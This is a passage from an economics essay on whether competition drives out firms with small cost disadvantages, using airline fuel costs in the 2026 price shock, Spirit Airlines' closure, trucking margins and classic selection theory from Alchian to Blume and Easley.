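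Gayle and Lin also describe earlier work with very different results. Duplantis (2011) estimated that airlines passed on 8% of an industry-wide change in fuel cost when capacity was constant and 89% when it was changing. Toru (2011) used a more detailed model of European airlines and found almost complete pass-through. These studies measure the response to airlines' fuel costs, whereas Gayle and Lin measure the response to crude oil, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Duplantis's result on capacity fits the Cournot account, in which the price rises only because firms supply less.

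### The jet fuel shock of 2026

This year's rise in fuel prices is close to a cost change that all airlines share, since every airline buys jet fuel and none can influence its price. In June, IATA forecast that the average price would rise by almost 70%. It also forecast that airlines' revenue would rise by 9.4% and their operating expenses by 13%, reducing their operating margin from 7.2% to 4.1%.

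Two hypothetical cases can be compared with the forecast, both with the same expenses of $1,117 billion. Revenue stays at its 2025 level in the first case and rises by the same amount as expenses in the second.

| Case for 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue unchanged from 2025 | 1,065 | −52 | −4.9% |
| IATA forecast | 1,165 | 48 | 4.1% |
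| Revenue rises as much as expenses | 1,193 | 76 | 6.4% |

Higher fares keep airlines far from the first case. In the last row, the margin would have fallen to 6.4% even if airlines had recovered every dollar, because the same profit would have been a smaller share of a larger revenue. This effect accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the margin.

Revenue rises by $100 billion and expenses by $128 billion, but the 78% ratio between them does not isolate how much of the higher fuel cost airlines pass on to customers. More flying accounts for little of the extra revenue, since IATA expects revenue per unit of capacity to rise by 8.8%. However, the war also closed airspace in the Gulf and sent passengers to other airlines between Europe and Asia, which would have raised some fares even with cheap fuel. Slower economic growth pushes fares down. Expenses other than fuel rose too, and airlines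 had hedged about a third of this year's fuel. All these figures are forecasts made in June.

Hedging does not clearly explain which region's airlines suffered most. European airlines had hedged 70% of their fuel before the crisis, while North American airlines had mostly stopped hedging. Yet IATA expects net margins to fall by 1.4 percentage points in Europe and by 1.0 in North America. The regions differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of what hedging is worth to a particular airline.

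The speed of a cost change also matters. According to ATC News' *Sudden Change is More Challenging Than High Fuel Prices*, jet fuel rose by roughly 40% in 2008 and the industry's operating margin fell from about 4% to around zero, because airlines could not raise fares quickly enough. Airlines sell many tickets well before departure, and cutting capacity takes time. The financial crisis that year probably contributed to the fall in margin. In June, IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, expected airlines to drop unprofitable routes to protect their margins and thought fares were unlikely to fall soon, according to CNA's *Global airlines slash 2026 profit forecast on fuel shock from Iran war* (2026).

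None of this shows what happens to one airline whose fuel planning is 1% worse than its competitors'. The Staples estimates are better evidence about a cost that one firm bears alone, even though they concern stationery.

### Software that every competitor can buy

An optimizer gives a cost advantage to the first company that builds or buys it, but as competitors adopt it, they share the same kind of savings. Google Cloud, for example, now sells AlphaEvolve to any customer, so a delivery company that uses it to improve its routes cannot expect to be the only one for long.

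Suppose the 24 firms in the market adopt a planner one after another, and it cuts each adopter's unit cost from $100 to $99.

| Firms with the planner | Price | Profit with it | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $101.00 | none have it | $1.00 |
| 1 | $100.96 | $3.84 | $0.92 |
| 6 | $100.76 | $3.10 | $0.58 |
| 12 | $100.52 | $2.31 | $0.27 |
| 18 | $100.28 | $1.64 | $0.08 |
| 23 | $100.08 | $1.17 | $0.01 |
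| 24 | $100.04 | $1.08 | all have it |

The first firm to adopt the planner loses some of its extra profit each time a rival adopts it, even though the planner still works as well as before. Each adopter expands its output, which lowers the price the others can charge. By the time adoption ends, nearly all of the saving has gone to customers.

A firm can still have a strong reason to buy the planner even when the software will give it no advantage over rivals. When 23 firms have the planner, the last one earns less than a cent without it and $1.08 with it. That $1.07 gain is more than the firm's entire profit before the planner existed.

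The software's seller can profit from this. If it charges each firm a flat fee of $1, every firm still gains by buying, whatever the others do. Once all 24 have paid, each is left with 8 cents, down from the $1 it earned before anyone had the planner. Some firms might then leave the industry, which would raise the price again. Competition between software sellers would lower the fee, so the outcome depends partly on how many good planners are on the market.

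In practice, firms adopt route-planning software more slowly and less evenly. A company needs accurate data about its vehicles and customers before the software can help much, and its dispatchers have to follow the plans. A large delivery network may also offer more ways to combine routes than a small one, so the same software can save different firms different amounts. An early adopter can earn good money before its competitors catch up, and perhaps use it to build something they do not have. In the long run, it keeps only the difference between its savings and theirs.

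The same reasoning applies to a deliberately weakened planner. If all 24 firms have the planner and one uses a cautious setting that saves 50 cents a unit instead of a dollar, that firm's profit falls from $1.08 to 31 cents. If the seller or a safety rule requires all of them to use the cautious setting, each still earns $1.04.

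## Whether markets remove slightly less efficient firms

When one of the 24 firms runs its planner on the cautious setting, it earns 31 cents while each rival earns $1.12. It still makes a profit, so nothing in the example forces it to close. Its long-run prospects depend on market selection, the process by which profitable firms grow and loss-making firms shrink or exit. Economists have disagreed since the early 1950s about how strict that process is.

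### Positive profit and maximum profit

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm cannot pick the action that will maximize its profit, because it cannot know in advance how each action will turn out. But it does not need to maximize profit to survive: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. On this view, a trucking company whose routes cost 5% more than necessary is safe if its rivals' routes cost 8% more than necessary.

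Stephen Enke (1951) drew a stricter conclusion for industries where firms compete actively. He argued that the only firms left in the long run will be those that have "almost or completely" optimized, whether by luck or by skill. Economists can then predict the industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize profit. Milton Friedman (1953) used similar reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. A business that happens to act like a maximizer gains resources and expands, while one that doesn't tends to need outside money to keep going. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the later debate to these arguments.

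Alchian considered the idea that perfect competition makes positive profit and maximum profit the same thing, and he thought it relied on a very implausible assumption. Thin margins make the idea more plausible. Suppose the best-run firm in a market has an operating margin of 4%. A rival that charges the same price breaks even when its costs are 4.2% higher, so firms' costs can differ by up to that much without any firm making a loss. If the best firm's margin is 1%, their costs can differ by only 1%. As the margin approaches zero, only firms that match the best firm's costs avoid a loss, which is close to Enke's conclusion. In the market of 24 firms, where the margin is about 1%, a firm whose unit cost is above $101.04 cannot profitably sell anything while its rivals' costs are $100.

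Even then, firms only have to match their best existing competitor. As Blume and Easley point out, if no firm in the market maximizes profit, selection cannot favour one that does.

The break-even gaps calculated earlier also show that a firm can absorb a much larger inefficiency in a single plan than in its total cost. Enke's "almost" therefore leaves considerable room for one mediocre plan, but very little for mediocre plans throughout a company.

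Alchian expected firms to cope with uncertainty largely by copying what seemed to work for others, including standard markups and accepted operating ratios. Copying makes firms more alike, but it may not bring any of them closer to the optimum. If every firm in an industry has copied the same inefficient practice, none faces pressure from competitors to drop it, at least until one of them tries something else.

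A firm's long survival does not prove that it is efficient. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A century-old company may be well run, but its age is weak evidence of that unless we know how many similar companies started when it did.

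### How fast a weaker firm falls behind

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) modelled selection through growth. As Blume and Easley describe the model, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms expand by reinvesting their profits. The most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate the industry. The time this takes depends on how much capital the business needs.

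Suppose two trucking companies start at the same size. Each has yearly revenue of 1.5 times its capital and reinvests all its profit, but one has a margin of 4% and the other 3%. Their capital grows by 6% and 4.5% a year. If they reinvest continuously, the weaker company's size relative to the stronger one after t years is e^(−0.015t), which reaches one half when

t = 0.693 / 0.015 ≈ 46 years

If the companies reinvest only once a year, the weaker one's relative size takes 49 years to halve. When it has halved, the weaker company is eight times its original size and the stronger one is sixteen times its original size, so few people would say that competition had removed the weaker company.

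In general,

years to halve = 0.693 / (revenue per dollar of capital × difference in margin)

The table applies this to businesses with different capital needs. A 1% gap on a quarter of costs produces a margin difference of roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

| Business | Revenue per dollar of capital | Years to halve, margin 1 point lower | Years to halve, margin 0.25 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
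| General utilities | 0.3 | 231 | 924 |
| The two trucking companies | 1.5 | 46 | 185 |
| The delivery company described earlier | 5.0 | 14 | 55 |
| Food wholesalers | 7.7 | 9 | 36 |

Tax and dividends lengthen all of these times. If the two trucking companies each pay out half their profit, the time doubles from 46 years to 92. Selection through growth is fairly quick in wholesaling but extremely slow for utilities.

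The example assumes that both companies keep growing at several percent a year, but their customers may not want that much more trucking. If demand grows more slowly than capacity, freight rates fall. A 3.5% fall would keep the companies' margins one point apart, but the stronger company would have a profit of about 0.5% and the weaker one a loss of about 0.5%.

A firm that is losing money can disappear much sooner. Suppose a company has $100 million of capital, half of it borrowed at 6%, and annual revenue of $150 million. At a margin of −2%, it loses $3 million a year on operations and owes another $3 million in interest. If it keeps replacing worn-out trucks, it needs about $6 million in cash every year to cover these losses. With $12 million in the bank, it can last two years without new money. Its lenders may act before then, because many loan agreements let them demand repayment once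 profit falls below an agreed level.

A one-point handicap makes bad years more frequent, though it will not usually push a firm's margin from 4% to −2% by itself. If annual margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points, a company that averages 4% loses money in 9% of years, and one that averages 3% does so in 16%. If the years are also independent, the chance of losses in two given consecutive years is 0.8% for the first company and 2.5% for the second. A small cost difference that barely affects growth can therefore triple the risk of consecutive losses, which worry banks.

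### Maximizing profit and staying alive

Higher earnings help a firm survive, but the best policy for its owners may not keep it alive longest. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study firms whose earnings fluctuate at random. Each firm adds its earnings to a reserve, pays its owners from it, and fails when it reaches zero. Owners value future payments less than present ones, and the policy that maximizes the value of their payments is to keep all earnings until the reserve reaches a ceiling, then pay out anything above it. Dutta and Radner prove that a firm following this policy is certain to fail in finite time, because the reserve can never grow past the ceiling and a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up.

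Suppose a firm earns an average of $4 million a year, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and its owners discount future payments at 10% a year. Dutta and Radner's equations then give a ceiling of $17.8 million for its reserve, and if the firm starts with a full reserve, it lasts 53 years on average. A second firm with the same earnings and starting reserve pays its owners a steady $2 million a year and keeps the rest. Its reserve tends to grow, and it has an 86% chance of never failing.

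As a result, the second firm's owners can expect payments worth about $18.6 million today, compared with $40 million for the first firm's owners. Still, that is slightly more than the $17.8 million in the reserve, so investors could reasonably have put up the money. Dutta and Radner show that when firms differ in productivity, the better ones can usually attract funds without maximizing profit. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit. The exception is when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never fund anything else. Planning software is easier to copy in this way than a trucking company with its depots and customers.

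The theorem concerns how much money a firm pays out, so it does not justify waste. A cheaper plan would raise the average earnings of both firms in the example. Dutta and Radner say they differ from Nelson and Winter mainly because they define profit as payments to owners, while Nelson and Winter define it as earnings. If firms retain their earnings and the highest earner grows fastest, a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model does select profit maximizers.

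However, when a plan affects risk as well as cost, the cheapest plan may not be the safest. The second firm adds an average of $2 million a year to its reserve. A plan that cost $400,000 more a year would still improve the firm's chance of never failing if the plan cut the standard deviation of earnings from $6 million to below about $5.4 million. Even the profit maximizers in Dutta and Radner's model choose safer activities when their reserves are nearly empty, and take on more risk for higher earnings as their reserves grow.

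A firm with market power may also improve its chance of survival by giving up some profit if doing so costs its rivals more, as Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*. Suppose one firm in the market of 24 supplies 1.5 units instead of one, and the others do not react. The price falls from $101 to $100.50. That firm's profit drops from $1 to 75 cents, but each rival's drops to 50 cents. Wasteful planning, by contrast, raises rivals' profits.

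### When prices swing as firms grow

Nelson and Winter kept prices fixed, so their model leaves out how a growing firm lowers the price of its product. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond. In their basic model, firms cannot borrow, so they buy all their inputs with retained earnings. A firm whose rate of return is consistently lower than another's eventually disappears if the two owners are equally patient.

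In Blume and Easley's examples, a more patient owner reinvests a larger fraction of revenue. This can make up for a slightly inferior plan. An owner who reinvests 96% will outgrow one who reinvests 95%, unless the second owner's firm has a return more than about 1% higher.

The result covers two trucking companies that offer the same service, and it supports Enke. The results are stranger when firms make different mixes of products. One of Blume and Easley's examples has two goods and four firms, which turn each unit of input into the following outputs.

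| Firm | Units of good X | Units of good Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The third and fourth firms are inefficient because the first two could together produce more from the same input. For example, giving 26% of the input to the first firm and 74% to the second yields 0.30 units of X and 0.76 of Y, which is more than the fourth firm's 0.70.

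Suppose that customers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the first firm grows too large, it produces a glut of X, the price of X collapses and the firm loses much of its capital. The second firm then has too large a share of the industry's money and produces a glut of Y. The third and fourth firms make more even mixes, so these swings hurt them less. Large swings reduce a firm's growth over time, since a firm that grows by half and then shrinks by 40% ends up 10% smaller than it began. When the two goods are poor enough substitutes, only the third and fourth firms remain, even though they are inefficient.

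An inventor who brings the first firm's technology into a market of inefficient firms can lose everything, even when starting with a third of the industry's capital. But if the first and second firms merged, they could divide their money sensibly between the two processes and would drive the others out.

This result requires unusual conditions. Customers must be so unwilling to substitute that a 10% change in relative prices moves relative quantities by only about 1%, and firms must have no access to a capital market. If investors could move money freely and foresaw returns correctly, they would fund only the efficient firms from the start. But when Blume and Easley add a capital market in which some investors have mistaken expectations, those investors can keep inefficient firms going indefinitely. For a slightly worse route planner, the simpler result about two firms selling the same product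 is more relevant.

### Small mistakes near the best decision

Market selection is weak when mistakes barely reduce profits. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) used the term near-rational for suboptimal behaviour that makes the person or firm lose very little. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* applies the idea to competitive firms that expand hiring and production when demand rises. Each firm loses only a little by following this policy instead of the optimal one, but if enough firms follow it, the whole economy's output can fluctuate.

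The losses are small because a smooth cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Take a shop that pays a fixed charge for each delivery and a storage cost that rises with the amount of stock it holds. Larger orders mean fewer deliveries but more storage. At the cheapest order size the two costs are equal, and if the shop orders k times that amount,

cost ÷ lowest cost = ½ (k + 1/k)

An order 10% too large raises this cost by only 0.45%, and one 20% too large raises it by 1.7%, but ordering twice the best amount raises it by 25%.

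If deliveries and storage make up a tenth of the shop's costs, the 10% error raises total costs by 0.045%, which reduces profit by about 2% at a 2% margin. If the shop earns five dollars of revenue for each dollar of capital, slower growth alone would take about 300 years to halve its size relative to a competitor that doesn't make the error, so the market is unlikely to correct its order sizes.

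This reasoning applies to errors in a decision, not to an optimality gap, which already measures the loss caused by the error. The flat curve only makes it likely that a roughly sensible decision will have a small gap.

In many scheduling problems, costs jump when a limit is passed, so a planner who is slightly wrong about the limit can make an expensive mistake. If a van holds 100 parcels, a depot needs ten vans for 1,000 parcels but eleven for 1,001, so one extra parcel adds 10% to the number of vans. Similarly, a route that runs five minutes past a driver's legal limit may need a second driver.

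Gradual improvement may not lead a firm to the most efficient method, either. Alchian described a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound because it would first have to go down. A dispatcher who improves routes by swapping two stops at a time can get stuck in the same way when the cheapest plan requires reorganizing several routes at once.

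The problem is smaller at scale, since a depot that needs 101 vans instead of 100 has added only 1% to its fleet. Good software reduces it further. Baty and Parmentier's aircraft assignment problem is lumpy, but their average gap was still well under 1%. So a lumpy problem can have many good solutions, but being approximately right does not guarantee that a planner will find one.

### Efficiency gaps among surviving plants

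Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that markets do not quickly remove the less efficient ones. In *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson (2010) compares plants within narrow American manufacturing industries by total factor productivity, which is output relative to a combined measure of labour, capital and materials. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. Hsieh and Klenow (2009) found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

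Taken literally, the American figure means that the weaker plant uses 92% more inputs per unit of output. A plant that inefficient could not survive in a thin-margin industry if it sold the same product at the same price and paid the same for its inputs. Some of the difference must therefore come from what the plants sell, what they pay or how economists measure their productivity.

Random measurement error cannot explain most of the productivity gap between plants. Syverson reports that about 60% to 80% of a plant's productivity lead or lag carries over to the next year. If true productivity never changed and the rest were noise, unrelated from one year to the next, noise would account for 20% to 40% of the variance. Removing it would lower the ratio from 1.92 to between 1.66 and 1.79. If there were no noise, plants would lose 20% to 40% of their lead or lag each year, so many weak plants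 would recover long before slow growth could make them unimportant.

Errors that persist from year to year are harder to remove. Researchers often measure capital by its value in the accounts, which may differ from what the machines can do. A plant can look more efficient just because its workers are more skilled. *Opening the Black Box*, which combines data on occupations with data on individual plants, finds suggestive evidence that productivity varies more in industries where tasks and skills vary more.

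Prices also distort measured productivity. Most datasets record a plant's revenue but not the number of units it sold, so a plant that can charge more appears more productive. The dispersion in productivity gets larger when economists count physical units instead, because efficient plants tend to charge less and revenue hides part of their advantage. The choice of statistical method seems to matter less. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two broad ways of estimating productivity from revenue and found similar dispersion and similar links to growth and survival. But both methods use the same records, so the comparison cannot rule out errors in those records.

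The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau regularly publish figures on productivity dispersion, covering all 86 manufacturing industries in the BLS classification from 1987 to 2021. Dispersion can result from progress, because new methods work well for some firms before others copy them or give up. A wide productivity gap between firms at one moment therefore does not prove that competition has failed.

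Productivity helps plants survive. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, Syverson (2012) reports that this holds for almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But when he, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger studied products for which they had data on physical quantities, such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar, they found that a change in demand for a plant's output affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal change in its physical productivity. New plants were more efficient than established ones on average, yet sold only a fraction as much, because building a customer base took time and investment.

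If that ratio held in other industries, a planner that made a firm 1% more productive but reduced demand by a quarter of a percent through worse service would not improve the firm's chances of survival. The estimate comes from factories making standardized goods, so the exact trade-off will be different for a delivery company. Even so, customers probably matter no less to a business that sells a service.

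Competition seems to remove the worst performers or make them improve. Across 443 American manufacturing industries, Syverson found that productivity varied less and its median was higher where customers could more easily switch between producers. Ready-mixed concrete gives a closer comparison, because the product is nearly uniform and too expensive to transport far, so each area is more or less a separate market. Areas with more construction had more producers close together. Their least productive plants were more productive than those elsewhere, and their average productivity was higher. These comparisons cannot distinguish whether the weakest producers left the market or improved, because either would raise the bottom of the range.

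Environmental regulation offers a rare chance to study plants with a known handicap. Under amendments to the US Clean Air Act, heavily polluting plants faced stricter rules if they were in counties that exceeded federal pollution limits. Michael Greenstone, John List and Syverson compared these plants with plants in cleaner counties and with plants in industries that polluted little, using nearly 1.2 million observations from 1972 to 1993. The stricter rules lowered the productivity of surviving plants by 4.8% on average. Many plants evidently stayed in business with a handicap of that size, although competitors in other counties did not have it. The estimate excludes plants that closed, so it does not show how many the handicap drove out of business.

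## Airlines and trucking: margins, cost gaps and failures

Airlines and trucking companies often earn too little profit to absorb a cost disadvantage as large as the regulated plants had. Airlines expect an operating margin of 4.1% in 2026. The average American truckload carrier, which hauls a full trailer for one customer at a time, earned a margin of 0.4% in 2025. If competition drives out firms whose costs are 1% too high, it should do so in these industries.

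### Fuel use at rival airlines

Carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel an aircraft burns, so they can be used to compare fuel, a large cost, across airlines. Cirium (2026), an aviation data company, ranks the 100 largest airlines by emissions per available seat-kilometre, which is one seat flown one kilometre, occupied or not. The table compares the first and third airlines in each of its regional rankings for 2025. The last column assumes that fuel makes up 25.4% of the first airline's costs, the industry average that year according to IATA.

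| Market | First, grams per seat-km | Third, grams per seat-km | Extra fuel | As a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within North America | Frontier, 54.5 | WestJet, 67.0 | 23% | 5.8% |
| Europe | Wizz Air, 53.1 | Transavia, 59.9 | 13% | 3.3% |
| Transpacific | Air Canada, 56.2 | Cathay Pacific, 59.8 | 6% | 1.6% |
| Latin America | JetSmart, 57.9 | VivaAerobus, 61.4 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Transatlantic | Virgin Atlantic, 53.7 | Aer Lingus, 56.2 | 5% | 1.2% |
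| Southeast Asia | VietJet, 64.5 | Lion Air, 67.1 | 4% | 1.0% |

The table omits less efficient airlines, so the full range is wider. Ryanair, which made more than a million flights in 2025, emits 62.7 grams per seat-kilometre across its network, 19% more than Wizz Air.

WestJet's gap of 23% is well above the 13.7% that would eliminate an average airline's operating profit this year. An airline can sustain a gap that large only if it recovers the money through higher fares or lower spending elsewhere.

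A premium cabin can bring in higher fares, but a business-class seat takes up the space of several economy seats, so an aircraft with business class burns more fuel per seat.

Older aircraft burn more fuel but can reduce other costs, such as rent. Frontier's fleet averages 4.8 years old and WestJet's 11.5. Suppose a newer aircraft would save 15% of a $5 million yearly fuel bill but costs $75,000 a month more to rent. It saves $750,000 a year in fuel and adds $900,000 in rent, so the older aircraft is cheaper. If fuel prices rise 70%, the fuel saving grows to $1.275 million and the newer aircraft becomes cheaper. An airline that burns more fuel than its rival may therefore have made a good decision at the prices it expected.

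Route length matters too, since take-off and climb use a lot of fuel however short the flight. In *Large carbon dioxide emissions avoidance potential in improved commercial air transport efficiency*, Gössling, Klöwer and colleagues analysed 27.5 million flights from 2023 and estimated that a full aircraft emits 57 grams per passenger-kilometre on a 10,000-kilometre flight and 83 grams on a 1,000-kilometre flight. Distance explains little of the difference between Frontier and WestJet, whose average flights within North America are about 1,400 and 1,350 kilometres long.

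Gössling and colleagues also compared aircraft on the same routes, which removes the effect of distance, using 13,666 pairs of cities served by more than one airline or aircraft configuration. If every flight had used the most efficient configuration already flying its route, emissions would have been 10.7% lower. The estimate is somewhat rough, because for about a fifth of all flights they had to use a worldwide average for how full the aircraft was.

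A 10.7% cut in airlines' 2025 fuel bill of $252 billion would have saved $27 billion, or 35% of that year's operating profit. Airlines would have had to pay for newer aircraft and remove some premium seats to achieve this, so the net gain would have been smaller.

Efficient airlines also can't expand fast enough to replace less efficient ones. In May 2026 manufacturers had unfilled orders for 18,100 aircraft, more than half the world's active fleet. IATA reports that the aircraft shortage stopped the industry's fuel efficiency from improving in 2024 and 2025, for the first time in its history. Some inefficient flights continue because governments subsidize them or require airlines to operate them.

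### Savings that airlines left unclaimed

Airlines can save some fuel without new aircraft. Captains help decide how much fuel to load, and extra fuel adds weight, which makes the aircraft burn more. They also influence how efficiently the aircraft flies and whether it taxis with an engine switched off.

Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, ran a field experiment on these habits with captains at Virgin Atlantic. They tested four management practices:

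- monitoring captains' performance
- giving captains feedback on it
- setting targets
- offering prosocial incentives, where good performance benefits someone else, such as a charity

The practices made captains significantly more productive at the fuel-saving tasks, and monitoring and targets worked particularly well. Captains' job satisfaction also rose.

Virgin Atlantic was paying for fuel that its captains could have saved, so it had a direct financial reason to change their habits, and it could do so with the same aircraft on the same routes. But if captains at other airlines had similar habits, Virgin Atlantic was at no disadvantage, like a runner in Alchian's race where everyone is loafing.

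Airlines also forgo revenue when they set fares. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) used the internal data and models of a large American airline to study how it chooses prices. At this airline, network planning decides which flights to offer, the pricing department draws up a list of possible fares, and revenue management controls how many seats to sell at each fare. All three departments supply inputs to a rule of thumb called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue.

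In its simplest form, the rule compares a certain sale now with a possible sale later. Suppose an airline can sell a seat today for $150 or hold it for a business traveller who might pay $400 next week. Holding the seat is worthwhile if

chance of the later sale × $400 > $150

that is, if the chance is above 37.5%. The answer is only as good as the forecast and the two fares.

The airline's forecasts were persistently biased, and the system ignored how a fare on one flight affects demand for its other flights. An earlier abstract of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* adds that the teams did not properly account for one another's errors, and that correcting only one team's bias had little effect on market outcomes.

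A company that installs a near-perfect optimizer in one department may gain much less than the optimizer's score suggests. For example, if an airline's forecast overstates late demand, the airline holds back too many seats and flies with some of them empty. The pricing department might respond by lowering fares. If someone then corrects only the forecast, the airline will sell more seats at fares that are now too low.

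Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated the fares the airline would charge if it acted as a single rational decision-maker. Overall welfare was lower under those fares than under the airline's actual practice. Rational pricing should be at least as good for the airline, so travellers presumably benefit from its mistakes.

Both studies show that large airlines can stay in business for years while missing savings and revenue they could have captured. Neither study compares its airline with a rival that had solved the same problem, so neither measures a competitive disadvantage.

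### Why Spirit Airlines closed

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying on May 2, 2026, after 34 years. It employed about 15,000 people, according to Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse* (2026). Fuel use was not the obvious problem, since Cirium ranked Spirit second-lowest in North America for 2025, at 57.4 grams per seat-kilometre, about 5% above Frontier and 14% below WestJet.

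Fortune (2026) reports that Spirit lost more than $2.5 billion between the start of 2020 and its first bankruptcy filing in November 2024. It filed again in August 2025 with $8.1 billion of debts and $8.6 billion of assets. In March 2026 it filed a restructuring plan that would have cut its fleet to 76 aircraft by August, according to CAPA's *Spirit Airlines suspends operations* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After 34 Years, Blames Higher Oil Prices* (2026) describes a deal with creditors under which Spirit would also have shed billions of dollars in debt and lease obligations and left bankruptcy by the summer.

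Then the war with Iran raised fuel prices. Jet fuel averaged about $96 a barrel in November 2025 (IATA, 2026). The price had doubled by April and was about $158 in May. Spirit's chief executive, quoted by ch-aviation, said the airline needed hundreds of millions of dollars more in cash and could not get it. Talks about a $500 million government rescue failed.

Spirit's 2025 emissions of 3.78 million tonnes imply that it burned about 9.4 million barrels of fuel. The fuel estimates below assume a full year of flying at that level and give a rough comparison of the sizes of these problems.

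| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Burning 1% more fuel, at $96 a barrel | 9 |
| Burning more fuel per seat than Frontier, at $96 a barrel | 45 |
| One percentage point of interest on $8.1 billion | 81 |
| Average loss from 2020 to November 2024 | more than 500 |
| A fuel price of $158 a barrel instead of $96 | 580 |

The last figure overstates what Spirit would have paid, because the airline was shrinking. Higher fares would also have covered part of the increase, and not all of Spirit's debts bore interest. Even so, the rise in the fuel price cost far more than Spirit's disadvantage against Frontier did, and about 60 times as much as a 1% gap in fuel planning.

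The effect of weak demand at profitable fares is harder to separate from Spirit's other problems. Larger airlines had copied Spirit's cheap, no-frills fares, and *Airways* (2026) reports that Delta called its Basic Economy ticket the "Spirit match fare". A traveller who pays the same price may well prefer the airline with more flights. *Airways* also lists a failed merger and grounded aircraft among Spirit's difficulties. IATA expects North American low-cost carriers to cope less well than the big network airlines this year, because they depend more on the weak domestic market and usually have no premium seats to sell.

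Operating inefficiency probably also contributed to Spirit's collapse, but on a larger scale than 1%. In Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, lawyers at Cleary argue that the first reorganization made little use of the legal tools for changing a company's operations. Bankruptcy law lets an airline reject expensive leases, for instance, which can save far more than better flight planning. The lawyers think Spirit's "business as usual" approach may have led to the second bankruptcy and the closure.

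Small savings might still have helped Spirit. If fuel made up a quarter of its costs, as at other airlines, its total costs in 2025 were roughly $3.3 billion. Saving 1% of that every year for five years would have left it with about $165 million more cash, a third of the rescue it was seeking. That might have kept it flying for a few more months, but it would not have replaced the $2.5 billion it had already lost.

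The evidence suggests that a 1% handicap does not decide which airlines survive. Rivals operate for years with fuel gaps worth several percent of total cost, and Spirit failed because of much larger problems. A 1% handicap would make an airline somewhat less able to survive the next shock.

### Trucking margins by segment

Trucking companies in several segments have even thinner profit margins. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's non-profit research organization, surveys American carriers every year. In its July report, ATRI (2026) put the average cost of operating a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, up 3.4% from the year before and the highest it has recorded. The margins below come from Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds*. The last column shows what the margin would be if a carrier's costs were 1% higher and its rates stayed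 the same.

| Segment | Operating margin, 2024 | Operating margin, 2025 | 2025 margin with 1% higher costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload | −2.3% | 0.4% | −0.6% |
| Refrigerated | below 0.6% | 0.6% | −0.4% |
| Flatbed | 0.4% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Tank | 1.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Less-than-truckload | about 11.6% | 11.6% | 10.7% |

Truckload carriers spent $2.21 a mile and, at a margin of 0.4%, made a profit of about 0.9 cents a mile. A 1% increase in costs would add 2.2 cents a mile, more than twice that profit. Less-than-truckload carriers spent more, $2.58 a mile, but made a profit of about 34 cents a mile.

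A dispatcher's plan influences both driver and fuel costs. Across the industry, drivers' pay and benefits came to $1.028 a mile and fuel to 48 cents, together nearly two thirds of total costs. Burning 1% more fuel would add about half a cent a mile, or roughly half of the average truckload carrier's profit per mile.

The survey behind these averages underrepresents truckload carriers, which handle 57% of the freight market but made up only a third of respondents. The averages also combine well-run carriers with struggling ones. ATRI found healthy margins among fleets with more than 1,000 trucks, and Lockridge (2026) notes in *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* that larger truckload fleets tended to spend less on repairs.

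### Why less-than-truckload carriers earn more

A person with one truck and the required permits can enter the truckload business and find loads through a broker. Truckload customers mostly want a full trailer moved from one place to another, and many carriers can do that. Newcomers buy trucks when rates are high, and when rates fall, they still own the trucks and compete for the remaining loads. This competition resembles the market of 24 firms, where each earned about 1%.

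A less-than-truckload carrier combines small shipments from many customers in the same trailer. It collects them locally, sorts them at a terminal, drives them to another terminal and delivers them from there. A newcomer would have to open terminals in many cities before it could offer much service, and would run partly empty trucks between them until it had enough customers. An established carrier with plenty of freight can fill its trailers and spread the cost of its terminals over more shipments, so a rival whose costs are 1% lower cannot quickly take its customers.

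Terminals also tie up capital, so a less-than-truckload carrier needs a higher margin than a truckload carrier to earn the same return on capital. Part of the difference in their margins may cover the cost of the terminals.

Special equipment does not give the same protection. Refrigerated carriers need costly trailers but earned a margin of only 0.6%, and flatbed carriers, which haul loads such as building materials, lost money. Tank carriers did better. They may benefit from longer contracts, which are more common for hauls that need specialized equipment, but their margins are not stable and more than doubled in one year.

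### On-board computers and who gained from them

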